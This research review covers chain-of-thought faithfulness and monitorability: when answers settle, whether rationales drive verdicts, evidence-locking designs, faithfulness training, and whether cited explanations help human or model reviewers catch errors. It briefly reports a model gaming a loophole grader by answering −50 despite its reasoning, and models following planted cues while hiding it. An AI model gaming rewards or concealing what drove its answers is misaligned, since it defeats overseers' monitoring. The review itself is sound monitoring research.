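Part of this gap may come from the monitor's instructions. A chain that discusses four options in turn gives a cautious reader little reason to name one, even if the chain is faithful.

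Some of the deliberation did reflect uncertainty. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. Those responses had 0.020 reconsiderations, sudden realizations or reversals per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. The abstract describes such moments as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but the rate in the rest was only about twice as high. These moments also did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence.

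Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the exact sentence at which the answer settles. They tested GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 4 26B on two mathematics datasets, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. After each sentence, they ended the reasoning, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence *p*ᵢ. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest rise:

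*i*\* = the sentence *i* with the largest *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁

If confidence after successive sentences is 0.20, 0.25, 0.90 and 0.92, the third sentence is the boundary because confidence rises by 0.65 there. The jumps were often sharp. For GPT-OSS on one mathematics dataset, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

Gemma reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the dataset, and GPT-OSS after 43% to 68%. The later boundary in GPT-OSS fits the weaker early signal that Cox and colleagues found in the same model. The text after the boundary often included phrases of doubt and repeated checks, but the forced answers stayed the same. Scalena and colleagues call this text *epiphenomenal*, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

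They checked this by altering numbers in GPT-OSS's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

This comparison may understate the importance of the later text, because the model still had the intact reasoning from before the boundary in the runs with late changes, but only the damaged part in the runs with early changes. If altering half the late numbers changes 28% of answers, the late text has some influence, at least when it conflicts with what came before.

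These percentages also don't show how often an answer is settled before any reasoning, because Scalena and colleagues dropped every chain where the model was already correct without reasoning, and every chain where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. The dropped chains would mostly have been for easy questions, which may explain why Scalena and colleagues found that model family mattered more than difficulty, while Boppana and colleagues found a large effect of difficulty.

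### Stronger models need the text less

If a model can solve a problem while processing the prompt, it has less need to work through it in writing. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that stronger base models do better without written reasoning. A base model has learned to predict text but hasn't yet been trained as an assistant or a reasoning model.

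They measure a base model's strength by its *perplexity* on a body of text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each actual next token)

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this kind of reasoning.

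*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a forum post from December 2026, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between the two. It also discusses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before writing a token. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses this design.

These results extend the 2023 finding by Lanham and colleagues that larger models changed their answers less often after reasoning. A later model may answer without written steps a question that requires them today. Pachocki and colleagues expect this to make more capable models harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

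But a model's ability to answer without written reasoning doesn't prove that it ignores the reasoning it does write. A person who can add two numbers in their head may still rely on a written sum. Pachocki and colleagues call this ability an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor.

### Can later text still change an early answer?

The false-reasoning test is the clearest evidence that reasoning can change a label that seemed settled. For Qwen2.5 7B on anachronisms, the probe's AUC rounded to 1.000. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed only 6% of answers, but replacing it with false reasoning changed 78%. The model usually didn't need its reasoning to reach the answer, yet it usually followed misleading reasoning when given it.

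In ordinary use, the model writes its own reasoning, which will rarely overturn the early answer if the two nearly always agree. The dots therefore give a better idea of how often reasoning is needed, while the false reasoning shows how much it can influence the label. If a classifier misreads a clause while writing its rationale, it could abandon a correct label it had already reached.

The opposite result is ambiguous too. A model that keeps the right answer despite a planted mistake may not be using its written reasoning, or it may have detected the mistake. Cox and colleagues point out that keeping a known answer may be the better behavior, even though a corruption test counts it as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

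Reasoning can also correct a first guess. Boppana and colleagues describe a case in which DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 code outputs. It first leaned toward the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38 the reasoning turned to how the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. A test that stopped at the first confident prediction would have recorded the wrong answer.

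Most checks confirm the first guess, so they look unnecessary in hindsight. The commitment boundary also depends on hindsight, because researchers locate it only after the chain is finished. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to recognize the boundary while the model was still writing, but the probes signaled it too early in up to about a fifth of chains on datasets they hadn't been trained on. Stopping the chain at an early signal risks cutting off a correction.

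Reasoning written after the answer is settled can still explain it accurately. One of the anachronism questions describes a man talking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A model may detect the anachronism at once and then write that iPhones didn't exist in 1945. If its answer was based on that fact, the explanation is faithful even though it was written afterward. Lanham and colleagues make the same point, but note that post-hoc reasoning has more ways to be unfaithful.

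### Easy labels and labels that take several steps

If a model can recognize the label almost at once, as it often can with a news topic or an obvious insult, the rationale probably had little effect on the label and is weak evidence of how the model chose it. Stopping the reasoning early in such cases can save a lot of computation. Boppana and colleagues cut DeepSeek-R1's token use on MMLU-Redux by 68% while keeping 97% of its performance.

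If working out the label takes several steps, the written reasoning is more likely to have helped produce it. When a contract states a general duty in one clause and an exception pages later, an early label may rest on the duty alone, and the model may find the exception while writing its reasoning. None of these studies tested long documents or required quotations, so this claim is extrapolated from mathematics, logic and exam questions. It also applies only to reasoning written before the label.

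A tester can measure how much reasoning affects the label by forcing the model to give a label before it reasons, then comparing that label with the one it gives after full reasoning. Suppose the two differ for 100 of 1,000 contracts, and reasoning corrects 70 labels and spoils 30. Reasoning then changed 10% of labels and raised accuracy by 4 percentage points. The rationales for the other 900 contracts may be accurate, but this test provides no evidence that they affected the label.

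With few possible labels, some of those matches will be coincidences, since two random guesses on a yes-or-no question agree half the time. An early label may also come from what contracts usually say. The tester should therefore look separately at contracts with unusual terms, where the usual label is wrong. The tester should also repeat the test when the model changes, because a stronger model may settle more of its labels before it writes anything.

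## Which designs make the cited evidence decide the verdict?

A model that sees only the cited evidence has to base its verdict on that evidence, the question and what it already knows. None of the other designs below guarantees this, though telling a model to rely on its notes, training it to reason more faithfully and computing evidence alongside the label can all be useful. Showing the deciding model only the evidence usually lowers accuracy, however, because it can't recover anything the evidence left out.

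### Locking the notes before the decision

In May 2026, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple proposed *Proof-Before-Preference* in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, for LLM judges that compare two summaries of a document. It has three turns:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, citing a passage for every note. It gives no verdict, and it can't edit the notes later.
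2. Using only the notes, the judge scores each summary on each criterion from 0 to 5.
3. The judge combines the scores into a verdict, which may be a tie, and justifies it in one sentence that refers to the notes.

Tapwal and colleagues compared this with two other protocols. One asked directly for a verdict and a short explanation. The other, called structured chain of thought, also told the judge to evaluate the four criteria. Most tests used 1,000 pairs of paraphrased summaries by the same language model, so neither summary should have been clearly better. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

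The cue was a pair of labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to an older extractive program. There were five conditions:

- *Blind*: no labels.
- *Truth*: the nominally correct labels.
- *Flip*: the labels swapped.
- *Placebo*: credible-looking badges that carry no information.
- *Reveal-After*: swapped labels first, then the correct ones after the judge has given a verdict.

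The table shows how often the judge changed its verdict in the Reveal-After condition. The last column shows how often it called a tie under Proof-Before-Preference when the labels were swapped.

| Judge | Changed, direct verdict | Changed, structured | Changed, Proof-Before-Preference | Ties, Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 80% | 22% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 80% | 5% | 91.7% |
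| Mistral 7B | 76% | 76% | 8% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 82% | 18% | 87.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 82% | 80% | 15% | 89.7% |

Showing labels from the start also had little effect under Proof-Before-Preference. Compared with no labels, correct labels raised the share of verdicts for the summary attributed to a language model by at most 1 percentage point under this protocol, versus 29 to 49 points with the direct prompt and 55 to 71 with the structured prompt.

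Much of this stability comes from ties. A tie was usually the right answer here, but a judge that always called a tie would also look perfectly resistant to labels, because its verdict would never change. Tapwal and colleagues also had the judges compare language-model summaries with extractive ones, and the judges almost always chose the language-model summaries. Those results aren't broken down by protocol, so they don't show whether a judge using locked notes can still pick the better of two unequal summaries.

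The changed-verdict figures may also reflect more than the influence of labels, because correcting the labels may itself have suggested that the first verdict was wrong. With the direct prompt, Mistral preferred the same summary in all 1,000 pairs when the labels were correct, and again in all 1,000 when they were swapped. Yet it changed 76% of its verdicts when the correct labels followed the swapped ones. Locked notes didn't fully prevent such changes. If Gemma's two figures in the table cover the same pairs, at least 143 of its 923 ties became preferences after the correction.

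The comparison with structured reasoning is weak, because the published prompt puts the verdict first, followed by an explanation of two to four sentences, and has no field for notes or scores. None of the five models reasons at length by default, so they wrote nothing before the verdict with either this prompt or the direct one. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of locking the notes from the benefit of writing any notes first.

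All five judges are also small, older models, and Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated runs. Differences of more than 50 points are unlikely to be sampling noise, but they may not carry over to larger models or other tasks.

The lock appears to be only an instruction to score from the locked notes. The published prompt also contains the document, both summaries and their labels, so a judge could reread the summaries or follow the labels while scoring. The labels could also have influenced the notes before the judge locked them.

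### Removing the source from the final decision

Singh tested the *evidence lock*, which doesn't rely on the judge following an instruction. One model call reads a question and two answers, then lists evidence and criteria without choosing a winner. A second call receives only that list and chooses A, B or a tie. In a stricter version, the *pointwise lock*, the model assesses each answer in a separate call, and a third call compares the two assessments.

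Singh compared both locks with two one-call prompts. With the standard prompt, the model gives reasoning and a verdict. With the structured prompt, it gives criteria and exact evidence before the verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 judged 1,500 pairs of answers under all four protocols, with each pair shown in both orders, for 24,000 judgments. The table shows how often the models' verdicts agreed with human preferences.

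| Protocol | Calls | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Tokens written per judgment (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 75.3% | 75.8% | 1,279 |
| Structured | 1 | 76.0% | 75.6% | 1,864 |
| Evidence lock | 2 | 71.7% | 70.0% | 4,183 |
| Pointwise lock | 3 | 67.3% | 69.2% | 6,825 |

Asking for evidence made almost no difference when the judge could still see the answers. Compared with the structured prompt, the evidence lock lowered agreement by 4.3 points for Claude (95% CI 2.8 to 5.7) and 5.6 points for GPT-5 (95% CI 4.2 to 7.0). The evidence lock also produced lower agreement than the standard prompt on all three datasets for both judges.

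The evidence lock also made judges more sensitive to answer order. Swapping the answers changed 18.9% of Claude's verdicts with the lock and 10.9% with the standard prompt. For GPT-5, the figures were 15.9% and 8.3%. With locked notes, the judges that Tapwal and colleagues tested became less sensitive to labels, so resistance to one irrelevant feature doesn't imply resistance to another.

The most likely explanation is that the notes left out something important. When another model compared Claude's explanations with the ones people gave for their preferences, Claude's included the decisive criterion 73.4% of the time with the standard prompt and 65.2% with the evidence lock. But the lock changed several things at once, adding a second call and removing the question as well as the answers. The human preferences also contained no ties, so if thin notes led the judge to choose "tie" more often,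 its agreement with people would have fallen.

Singh recommends keeping the notes for review while letting the final judge see the source. That protects accuracy but no longer guarantees that the notes decide the verdict, since the judge can again rely on something that isn't in them.

### Extracting passages for a separate classifier

Separating extraction from classification is an older idea. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) traces it to Lei and colleagues, who in 2016 trained one neural network to pick passages and another to classify the text from those passages alone. If *x* is the document and *e* the extracted passage, the second network satisfies:

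*p*(*y* | *x*, *e*) = *p*(*y* | *e*)

If a classifier sees only the chosen passage, the rest of the document can't directly affect the label. But the classifier may still ignore the passage. Given only clause 7 and the hypothesis "All copies must be destroyed", for example, it could answer "contradicted" by guessing from what such contracts usually say.

The equation also doesn't show why the extractor chose that passage. Suppose a senior partner writes in a note that the answer should be "entailed". If the extractor's input includes the note, it might pass on only clause 6, the general duty to destroy, and the classifier would then answer "entailed". The verdict would follow from the quoted clause, but the note would have determined which clause was quoted, so the post-rationalization would be in the choice of evidence instead of the explanation.

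Training the two networks together can create a similar problem, because the extractor can infer the label itself and pick passages that signal it to the classifier. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) avoids this "dominant selector" problem by training the classifier on full texts, so that the passages explain its decisions without determining them. The drawback is that the classifier again receives text outside the selected passages.

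An extractor can also be trained not to leave out relevant text. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* describes how Yu and colleagues added a third network in 2019. This network is trained to predict the label from the discarded text, while the extractor is trained to make that prediction fail. In the contract example, if the extractor discarded clause 7, the third network could use the exception to predict the label, so training would push the extractor to include the clause.

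### A comparison on death-investigation reports

*Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (Gupta, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) compared several such designs. The task was to predict whether a death was a suspected overdose, using reports written soon after the death. Official confirmation can take months.

The extractor was a small model that picked whole sentences from the report. Three larger models had labeled its training data by marking sentences that were evidence for any of 18 features chosen by experts, such as past opioid use or injection equipment at the scene. Because the extractor was trained to find evidence of these features rather than to support a verdict, it should be less likely to pick sentences that suit a label it has already reached.

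Gupta and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B as classifiers with different inputs. They also tried replacing quotations with stock statements such as "There is injection equipment reported on-scene." The table gives macro-F1 on 927 test reports.

| Design | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | 0.811 | 0.766 |
| Extracted sentences only | 0.778 | 0.765 |
| Report and extracted sentences | 0.829 | 0.831 |
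| Report and stock statements | 0.812 | 0.776 |
| Report only, with the model writing both statements and label | 0.779 | 0.768 |

The paper says that classifiers did significantly worse with only the extracted sentences than with the full report. That fits the Llama results, but Qwen's accuracy differed by only about three reports out of 927. For Qwen, at least, a classifier given only the extracted sentences did about as well as one given the full report.

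Both models were most accurate when given the report and the extracted sentences together. Compared with using the report alone, Llama classified about 14 more reports correctly, which could be chance, and Qwen classified about 56 more. The sentences probably helped by drawing attention to relevant details, but this design doesn't guarantee that they determined the label, since the classifier could still rely on anything else in the report.

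Gupta and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In one case, the extractor found mentions of a cut straw, a loose pill and powder, but the classifier still missed the suspected overdose. The researchers think it gave too much weight to the family's denial of drug use. In another, the extractor passed on only sentences saying that no illicit drugs were found and that the person wasn't known to use drugs or alcohol. The classifier relied on that evidence and chose the wrong label. A reviewer could have caught the first error from the quotations alone, but would have had to read the report to catch the second.

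Extraction errors were common. The three larger models agreed only moderately on which sentences counted, with a kappa of 0.36 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). The extractor's F1 for finding the right features was 0.60, and rose to 0.68 after experts corrected its training data. All 18 features concern drugs, so a sentence about heart disease might never reach the classifier even if it pointed to another cause of death.

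### Training reasoning that predicts behavior

Another approach leaves the source in view and trains the model to write reasoning that reflects how it chose its answer. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict how the first would answer a changed question. With planted cues, the method works as follows:

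1. The model answers a question with a cue in the prompt, then the same question without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue and the model's reasoning and answer. It predicts what the model answered without the cue.
3. If the prediction is right, the reasoning becomes a positive training example.
4. If it is wrong, the reasoning becomes a negative example. The model being trained then rewrites it to acknowledge the cue, with up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
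5. Training makes positive examples more likely and negative ones less likely, and the process repeats for up to six rounds.

Leaving out a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite, the quantity that training minimizes for each question is:

loss = −*R* log *p*(positive example) − 0.4 *R* log(1 − *p*(negative example))

The weight *R* depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone.

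In the contract example, suppose the model answers "contradicted" with a partner's note in the prompt and "entailed" without it. If the reasoning only quotes clause 7, the simulator will predict "contradicted" both times and be wrong about the prompt without the note. If the reasoning says that the answer follows the partner's opinion, the simulator can predict the change. Saying this when the note had no effect would also lead to a wrong prediction, so training discourages that too.

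Hase and Potts tested GPT-OSS 120B on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence entails another. Before training, a monitor reading the model's reasoning detected 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the answer. After training, it detected 87%, with a false positive rate below 3%. For Qwen3 235B on exam questions, training beat the best prompt by 25 points on a score that combines recall with the false positive rate.

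The training changed what the model disclosed more than what it relied on. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut that her husband had been saving, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model mentioned her opinion in passing and answered "no" on other grounds. After training, it still answered "no" but disclosed that her opinion had decided the answer. It wrote that eating the donut would normally count as unacceptable, but that it would adjust its answer to match her view.

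The improvement was much smaller for other kinds of change. When the second question covered something related instead of removing a cue, the simulator's accuracy rose by about two points at most. On two of the four datasets in the main test, the gain came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. Training on one kind of change didn't help with the other. Training also raised the combined score from 34% to 72% for cues that favored an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Accuracy on the original task usually changed by no more than one or two points.

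None of these tests required quotations. One could adapt the method by deleting or rewriting the quoted clause and rewarding rationales that let the simulator predict the new label. The small gains on related questions suggest that this would be harder than training a model to report that it followed a cue.

### Rewarding reasoning that is informative about the answer

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, use a reward that needs no cues. It is based on *mutual information*, which here measures how much the reasoning reveals about the answer beyond what the prompt already reveals. For each question, the model writes 16 chains of thought. The reward for a chain *z* followed by an answer *y* is:

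reward = log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) − log(average of *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*ₖ) over all 16 chains)

In the earlier example, the probability of "contradicted" was 0.95 when the reasoning quoted clause 7, 0.20 when it quoted clause 6 and 0.725 on average. A chain that quotes clause 7 and ends in "contradicted" receives a reward of log(0.95 / 0.725) ≈ 0.27. If the probability were 0.95 regardless of the reasoning, the reward would be log(0.95 / 0.95) = 0. Training therefore favors reasoning that affects the answer.

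But the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. A chain that quotes clause 6 and ends in the wrong label, "entailed", gets a reward of log(0.80 / 0.275) ≈ 1.07, about four times as much, because few other chains make that label likely. Anwar and colleagues therefore scale and cap this reward and add it to an ordinary reward for success on the task.

They tested it on tasks with a loophole that let a model score well without solving the problem. In one, the grader accepted any negative number as the answer to a math problem. A model also trained to satisfy a monitor of its reasoning wrote a plausible solution to a problem about melting snowballs, arrived at 1/2, then answered −50. With the extra reward, the model again arrived at 1/2 in its reasoning and this time gave that as its answer, but the correct answer was 1/5.

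Across several tasks, the extra reward reduced this kind of mismatch and helped monitors judge the answer from the reasoning. On a coding task, an LLM judge's rating of how completely the reasoning accounted for the answer rose from 1.7 to 2.6 out of 4, but it barely changed on the math problems. The extra reward may lower accuracy. On science questions, GPT-OSS 120B finished one run with the reward at 81.6% accuracy, compared with 91.4% without it, though it reached at least 90% in two runs with the reward and different prompts.

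Anwar and colleagues show that this kind of information is necessary but not sufficient for the reasoning to be useful to a monitor. A chain also carries this information if it justifies an answer reached on other grounds or states the answer early. When a prompt revealed that predictable answers would earn a reward, 55% of chains contained at least two copies of the answer, compared with 4% under the standard prompt.

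*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that ordinary training on correct answers can also make reasoning more useful to a monitor, though training on very hard problems produced almost no gain. More monitorable models attended more to the prompt, but often attended less to the reasoning when producing their answers. Reasoning can therefore become a better guide to the answer without influencing it more.

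### Evidence from a classifier that writes no reasoning

Some recent classifiers, called *System One models*, are language models adapted to return a probability for each label without writing any text. Cheng and colleagues developed Jevidence in November 2026 to add evidence to their decisions. The method has a training stage and a fast scoring stage:

1. Split each training document into units, such as sentences or table rows. Delete them one at a time and record how much the probability of the model's chosen label falls.
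2. Record how much attention the model pays to each unit from the last few positions in the prompt. *Attention* is the weight a model gives to earlier tokens when it processes a later one.
3. Train a linear probe to predict the effects of deletion from the attention.
4. For a new document, run the classifier once and use the probe to rank the units as evidence.

The probe needs no human-marked passages. It adds 2% to 7% to the classifier's running time, whereas deleting every unit in turn takes more than 30 times as long.

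Cheng and colleagues compared the method with deletion on 3,279 questions. For 20 of 24 models, the method's top-ranked unit matched the annotators' evidence more often than the unit whose deletion had the largest effect, even though the method's training targets came from deletion.

Matching human evidence doesn't show that the classifier used that evidence. Cheng and colleagues look for passages relevant to the question "regardless of the model's output". When the classifier's answer is wrong, Jevidence also finds the right evidence more often than deletion does. In the contract example, Jevidence might return clause 7 even though the classifier answered "entailed" because of clause 6. That would help a reviewer notice the error, but it would misrepresent what produced the label.

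Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They inserted a correct answer, a wrong answer or just the letter "x" into questions about financial reports and asked whether the inserted answer was correct. Jevidence found the annotators' evidence about equally well in all three versions, while the deletion method did noticeably worse with the wrong answer or the letter. Stability is useful when the goal is to find relevant text, but if the model relied on different passages in each version, a faithful method should have returned different passages.

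Deletion is also an imperfect standard, since it misses evidence that appears twice. When the two methods disagree, Jevidence may have found evidence that deletion missed, or it may have returned a passage that the classifier didn't use. Rewriting the top-ranked passage so that the correct label changes would help distinguish these cases.

Passages can be enough for a classifier to reach its verdict without being the evidence an expert would choose. One method in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* hides as much of a court decision as it can without changing the classifier's prediction, but legal experts disagreed with the evidence that such methods selected.

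### Guarantees, measurements and costs

| Design | What it guarantees | What the studies measured | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Before-Preference (Tapwal and colleagues) | Cited notes exist before the verdict. The published prompt still shows the sources. | Verdicts changed after a label correction: 5–22%, compared with 76–85% for direct verdicts | Extra turns and many more ties; running cost not measured |
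| Evidence lock (Singh) | The final call can use the sources only through the notes. | Agreement with human preferences 4.3–5.6 points lower than with a structured prompt | Two calls and over twice as many tokens as the structured prompt |
| Extracted sentences only (Gupta and colleagues) | The classifier can't use the rest of the report. The extractor may omit something important. | Macro-F1 of 0.765–0.778, compared with 0.766–0.811 for the full report | A trained extractor, whose errors affect the label |
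| Extracted sentences and full report (Gupta and colleagues) | The quotations are genuine. They may not have decided the label. | Macro-F1 of 0.829–0.831 | A trained extractor and a longer input |
| Counterfactual simulation training (Hase and Potts) | None for a single rationale. The model may still follow the cue. | Detection of cue influence on SNLI rose from 12% to 87% | Further training, usually with a change of no more than 1–2 points in accuracy |
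| Reward for informative reasoning (Anwar and colleagues) | None for a single rationale. Reasoning and answer may be wrong together. | Fewer answers that contradicted the reasoning | Sixteen chains per training question and possibly lower accuracy |
| Jevidence (Cheng and colleagues) | The evidence consists of real passages. It has no effect on the label. | Closer match to human evidence than deletion for 20 of 24 models | 2–7% more running time and access to the model's internals |

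## Do cited explanations help a reader catch wrong verdicts?

Cited explanations usually help readers check answers faster, but don't reliably help them catch wrong ones. Showing readers passages from the source seems to do little harm, but showing them an argument for an answer can lead them to accept more errors.

Quotations may help a reviewer catch errors because checking one clause takes far less effort than rereading the whole contract. But a convincing rationale may also lead the reviewer to stop reading too soon, even when the model has quoted the duty to destroy in clause 6 and missed the exception in clause 7.

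### Getting readers into the sources

In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that shows the evidence behind a citation in steps. A reader clicks a sentence in an AI-written answer and sees the separate claims in it, with counts of the excerpts that support or contradict each one. The reader can then open an excerpt in its source paper or see excerpts from the studies that the paper cites.

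Fifteen graduate and medical students spent ten minutes reviewing one claim with this interface and ten reviewing another with a chatbot that answered questions about the cited papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average of 4.13 for factual correctness with the new interface and 3.07 with the chatbot. The students also answered 51.3% of questions about the evidence correctly with the new interface and 17.3% with the chatbot, although the researchers had drawn those questions from the new interface's lists.

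The students read the sources closely, opening a median of 20 excerpts in the original papers. But the study measured how well they could restate a claim, not how often they rejected a wrong one. Only seven of the 15 students filtered for excerpts that directly contradicted the claim, the step most likely to expose an error.

### Faster checks, missed errors

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, directly measured how well readers catch errors. They asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science news articles, such as a study's location or main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third had an AI-written explanation.

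| Measure | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last row is a calculation from the two rows above it. Correctly accepted answers count toward both accuracy and acceptance, so the gap between the two rates depends only on how readers handled the wrong answers:

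share of wrong answers caught = 1/2 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

The explanation group was significantly worse at catching wrong answers, but it accepted nearly all the right ones, which offset most of its misses. The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be noise.

The set-up may have exaggerated the harm. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify whatever answer it received, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Anyone who believed this had good reason to defer to the explanation. However, the model sometimes generated arguments against a wrong answer despite its instructions.

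Passages also have limits. When an answer summarized or listed several points, people given the full article were significantly more accurate than those given an explanation. They were also more accurate than those given three paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance.

Highlighting alone can have a similar effect. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, had models write a chain of thought with colored highlights linking its statements to facts in the question. They showed 63 students either the highlighted version or the same text without highlights, and gave them up to two minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The highlights cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds and made students better at recognizing right answers but worse at catching wrong ones.

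The table below compares this result with two other studies. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims with a ChatGPT explanation, retrieved passages or no evidence. In *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), 14 people checked answers from AI agents that browse the web, using either ordinary source links or live copies of the important pages with the evidence highlighted and the agent's search filters still in place. The percentages show how often people responded correctly.

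| Study | Comparison | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Highlighted reasoning vs. plain reasoning | 84.5% vs. 78.8% | 54.8% vs. 72.2% |
| *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* | Explanation vs. no evidence | 87% vs. 61% | 35% vs. 49% |
| *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* | Passages vs. no evidence | 79% vs. 61% | 54% vs. 49% |
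| Zhang and colleagues | Live evidence pages vs. links | 96.4% vs. 89.3% | 67.9% vs. 60.7% |

Passages and live pages helped readers when the answer was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. The evidence of a gain on wrong answers is weak, though, because in the web study the gain was only two correct responses out of 28, from 17 to 19. The evidence that live pages save time is stronger. On tasks people got right, they averaged 130 seconds with live pages and 168 with links.

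Reviewers' overall accuracy can improve even when they miss more errors. Suppose a model labels 1,000 contracts and gets 100 wrong, and reviewers perform like the students in the highlighting study. With highlights, their overall accuracy rises from 78.2% to 81.5% because they reject fewer correct labels, but the number of wrong labels they accept also rises, from about 28 to 45. If accepting a wrong label does much more harm than rechecking a correct one, the highlights make the process worse.

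### Evidence next to the explanation

Persuasive explanations may do less harm when the evidence is easy to open. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI verdict and two evidence documents that they could open with one click. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

Readers used 35.5% of the wrong verdicts when they saw only the verdict and the model's certainty. They used 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the model's uncertainty. These differences weren't statistically significant. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations focused on the evidence made flaws easier to spot.

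Every group could open the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much the evidence itself helped. Explanations did partly replace reading, since 83% of people without an explanation opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Even with explanations, a far larger share opened the documents than in earlier studies with links to outside websites, where Warren and colleagues report that only 10% to 28% of people clicked.

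A citation can also show how a system reached a figure. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot for analyzing website visits. Hovering over a figure such as "31.30%" shows which visitors the system counted and each step of the calculation. In two experiments with 90 people each, people rated correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate when they had these citations than when they had no explanation. The increase came from an experiment in which every claim was correct, so it could be partly because citations make any claim more believable. The decrease is better evidence that people used the steps to find errors.

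### Stated trust and accuracy

People can rate wrong answers almost as accurate as correct ones. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a gardening, mathematics or medical question. Some screenshots included source icons or confidence ratings. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.78 on average and that of incorrect answers 3.63. One incorrect answer calculated acceleration by multiplying force by mass instead of dividing, an error an attentive reader could have caught without any source.

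Before participants learned whether the answer was right, their trust in the chatbot differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation between correct and incorrect answers. Afterward, the difference was almost two standard deviations. Source icons produced slightly more initial trust than confidence percentages, but that difference disappeared once participants knew whether the answer was right. Participants couldn't open the sources, so the experiment tested the effect of seeing source icons rather than of checking sources.

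Asking people whether they trust an explanation can also fail to show how much it influences them. In the study by Irons and colleagues, participants trusted the AI explanations about as much as others trusted the paragraphs or the full article. But the group that saw explanations trusted the *answers* more, averaging 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.1 for the full article and 4.3 for the paragraphs, and it also missed the most errors.

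### When the reviewer is a model

Many organizations use an LLM judge instead of a human reviewer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 such judges that can read both images and text. The study had no human subjects, so its results don't show how human readers would behave.

Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was right. Only the explanation varied. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average. An ordinary justification lowered this rate by 12.7 percentage points, a chain of thought by 13.8 and a deliberately persuasive argument by 12.5. On average, persuasive arguments reduced rejections no more than ordinary justifications did.

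As a control, some judges' prompts included empty explanations, which mentioned examining "key visual elements" but gave no details of the particular image. These made judges slightly more likely to reject answers. The mere presence of an explanation therefore doesn't account for the effect, which seems to require text that supports the specific answer.

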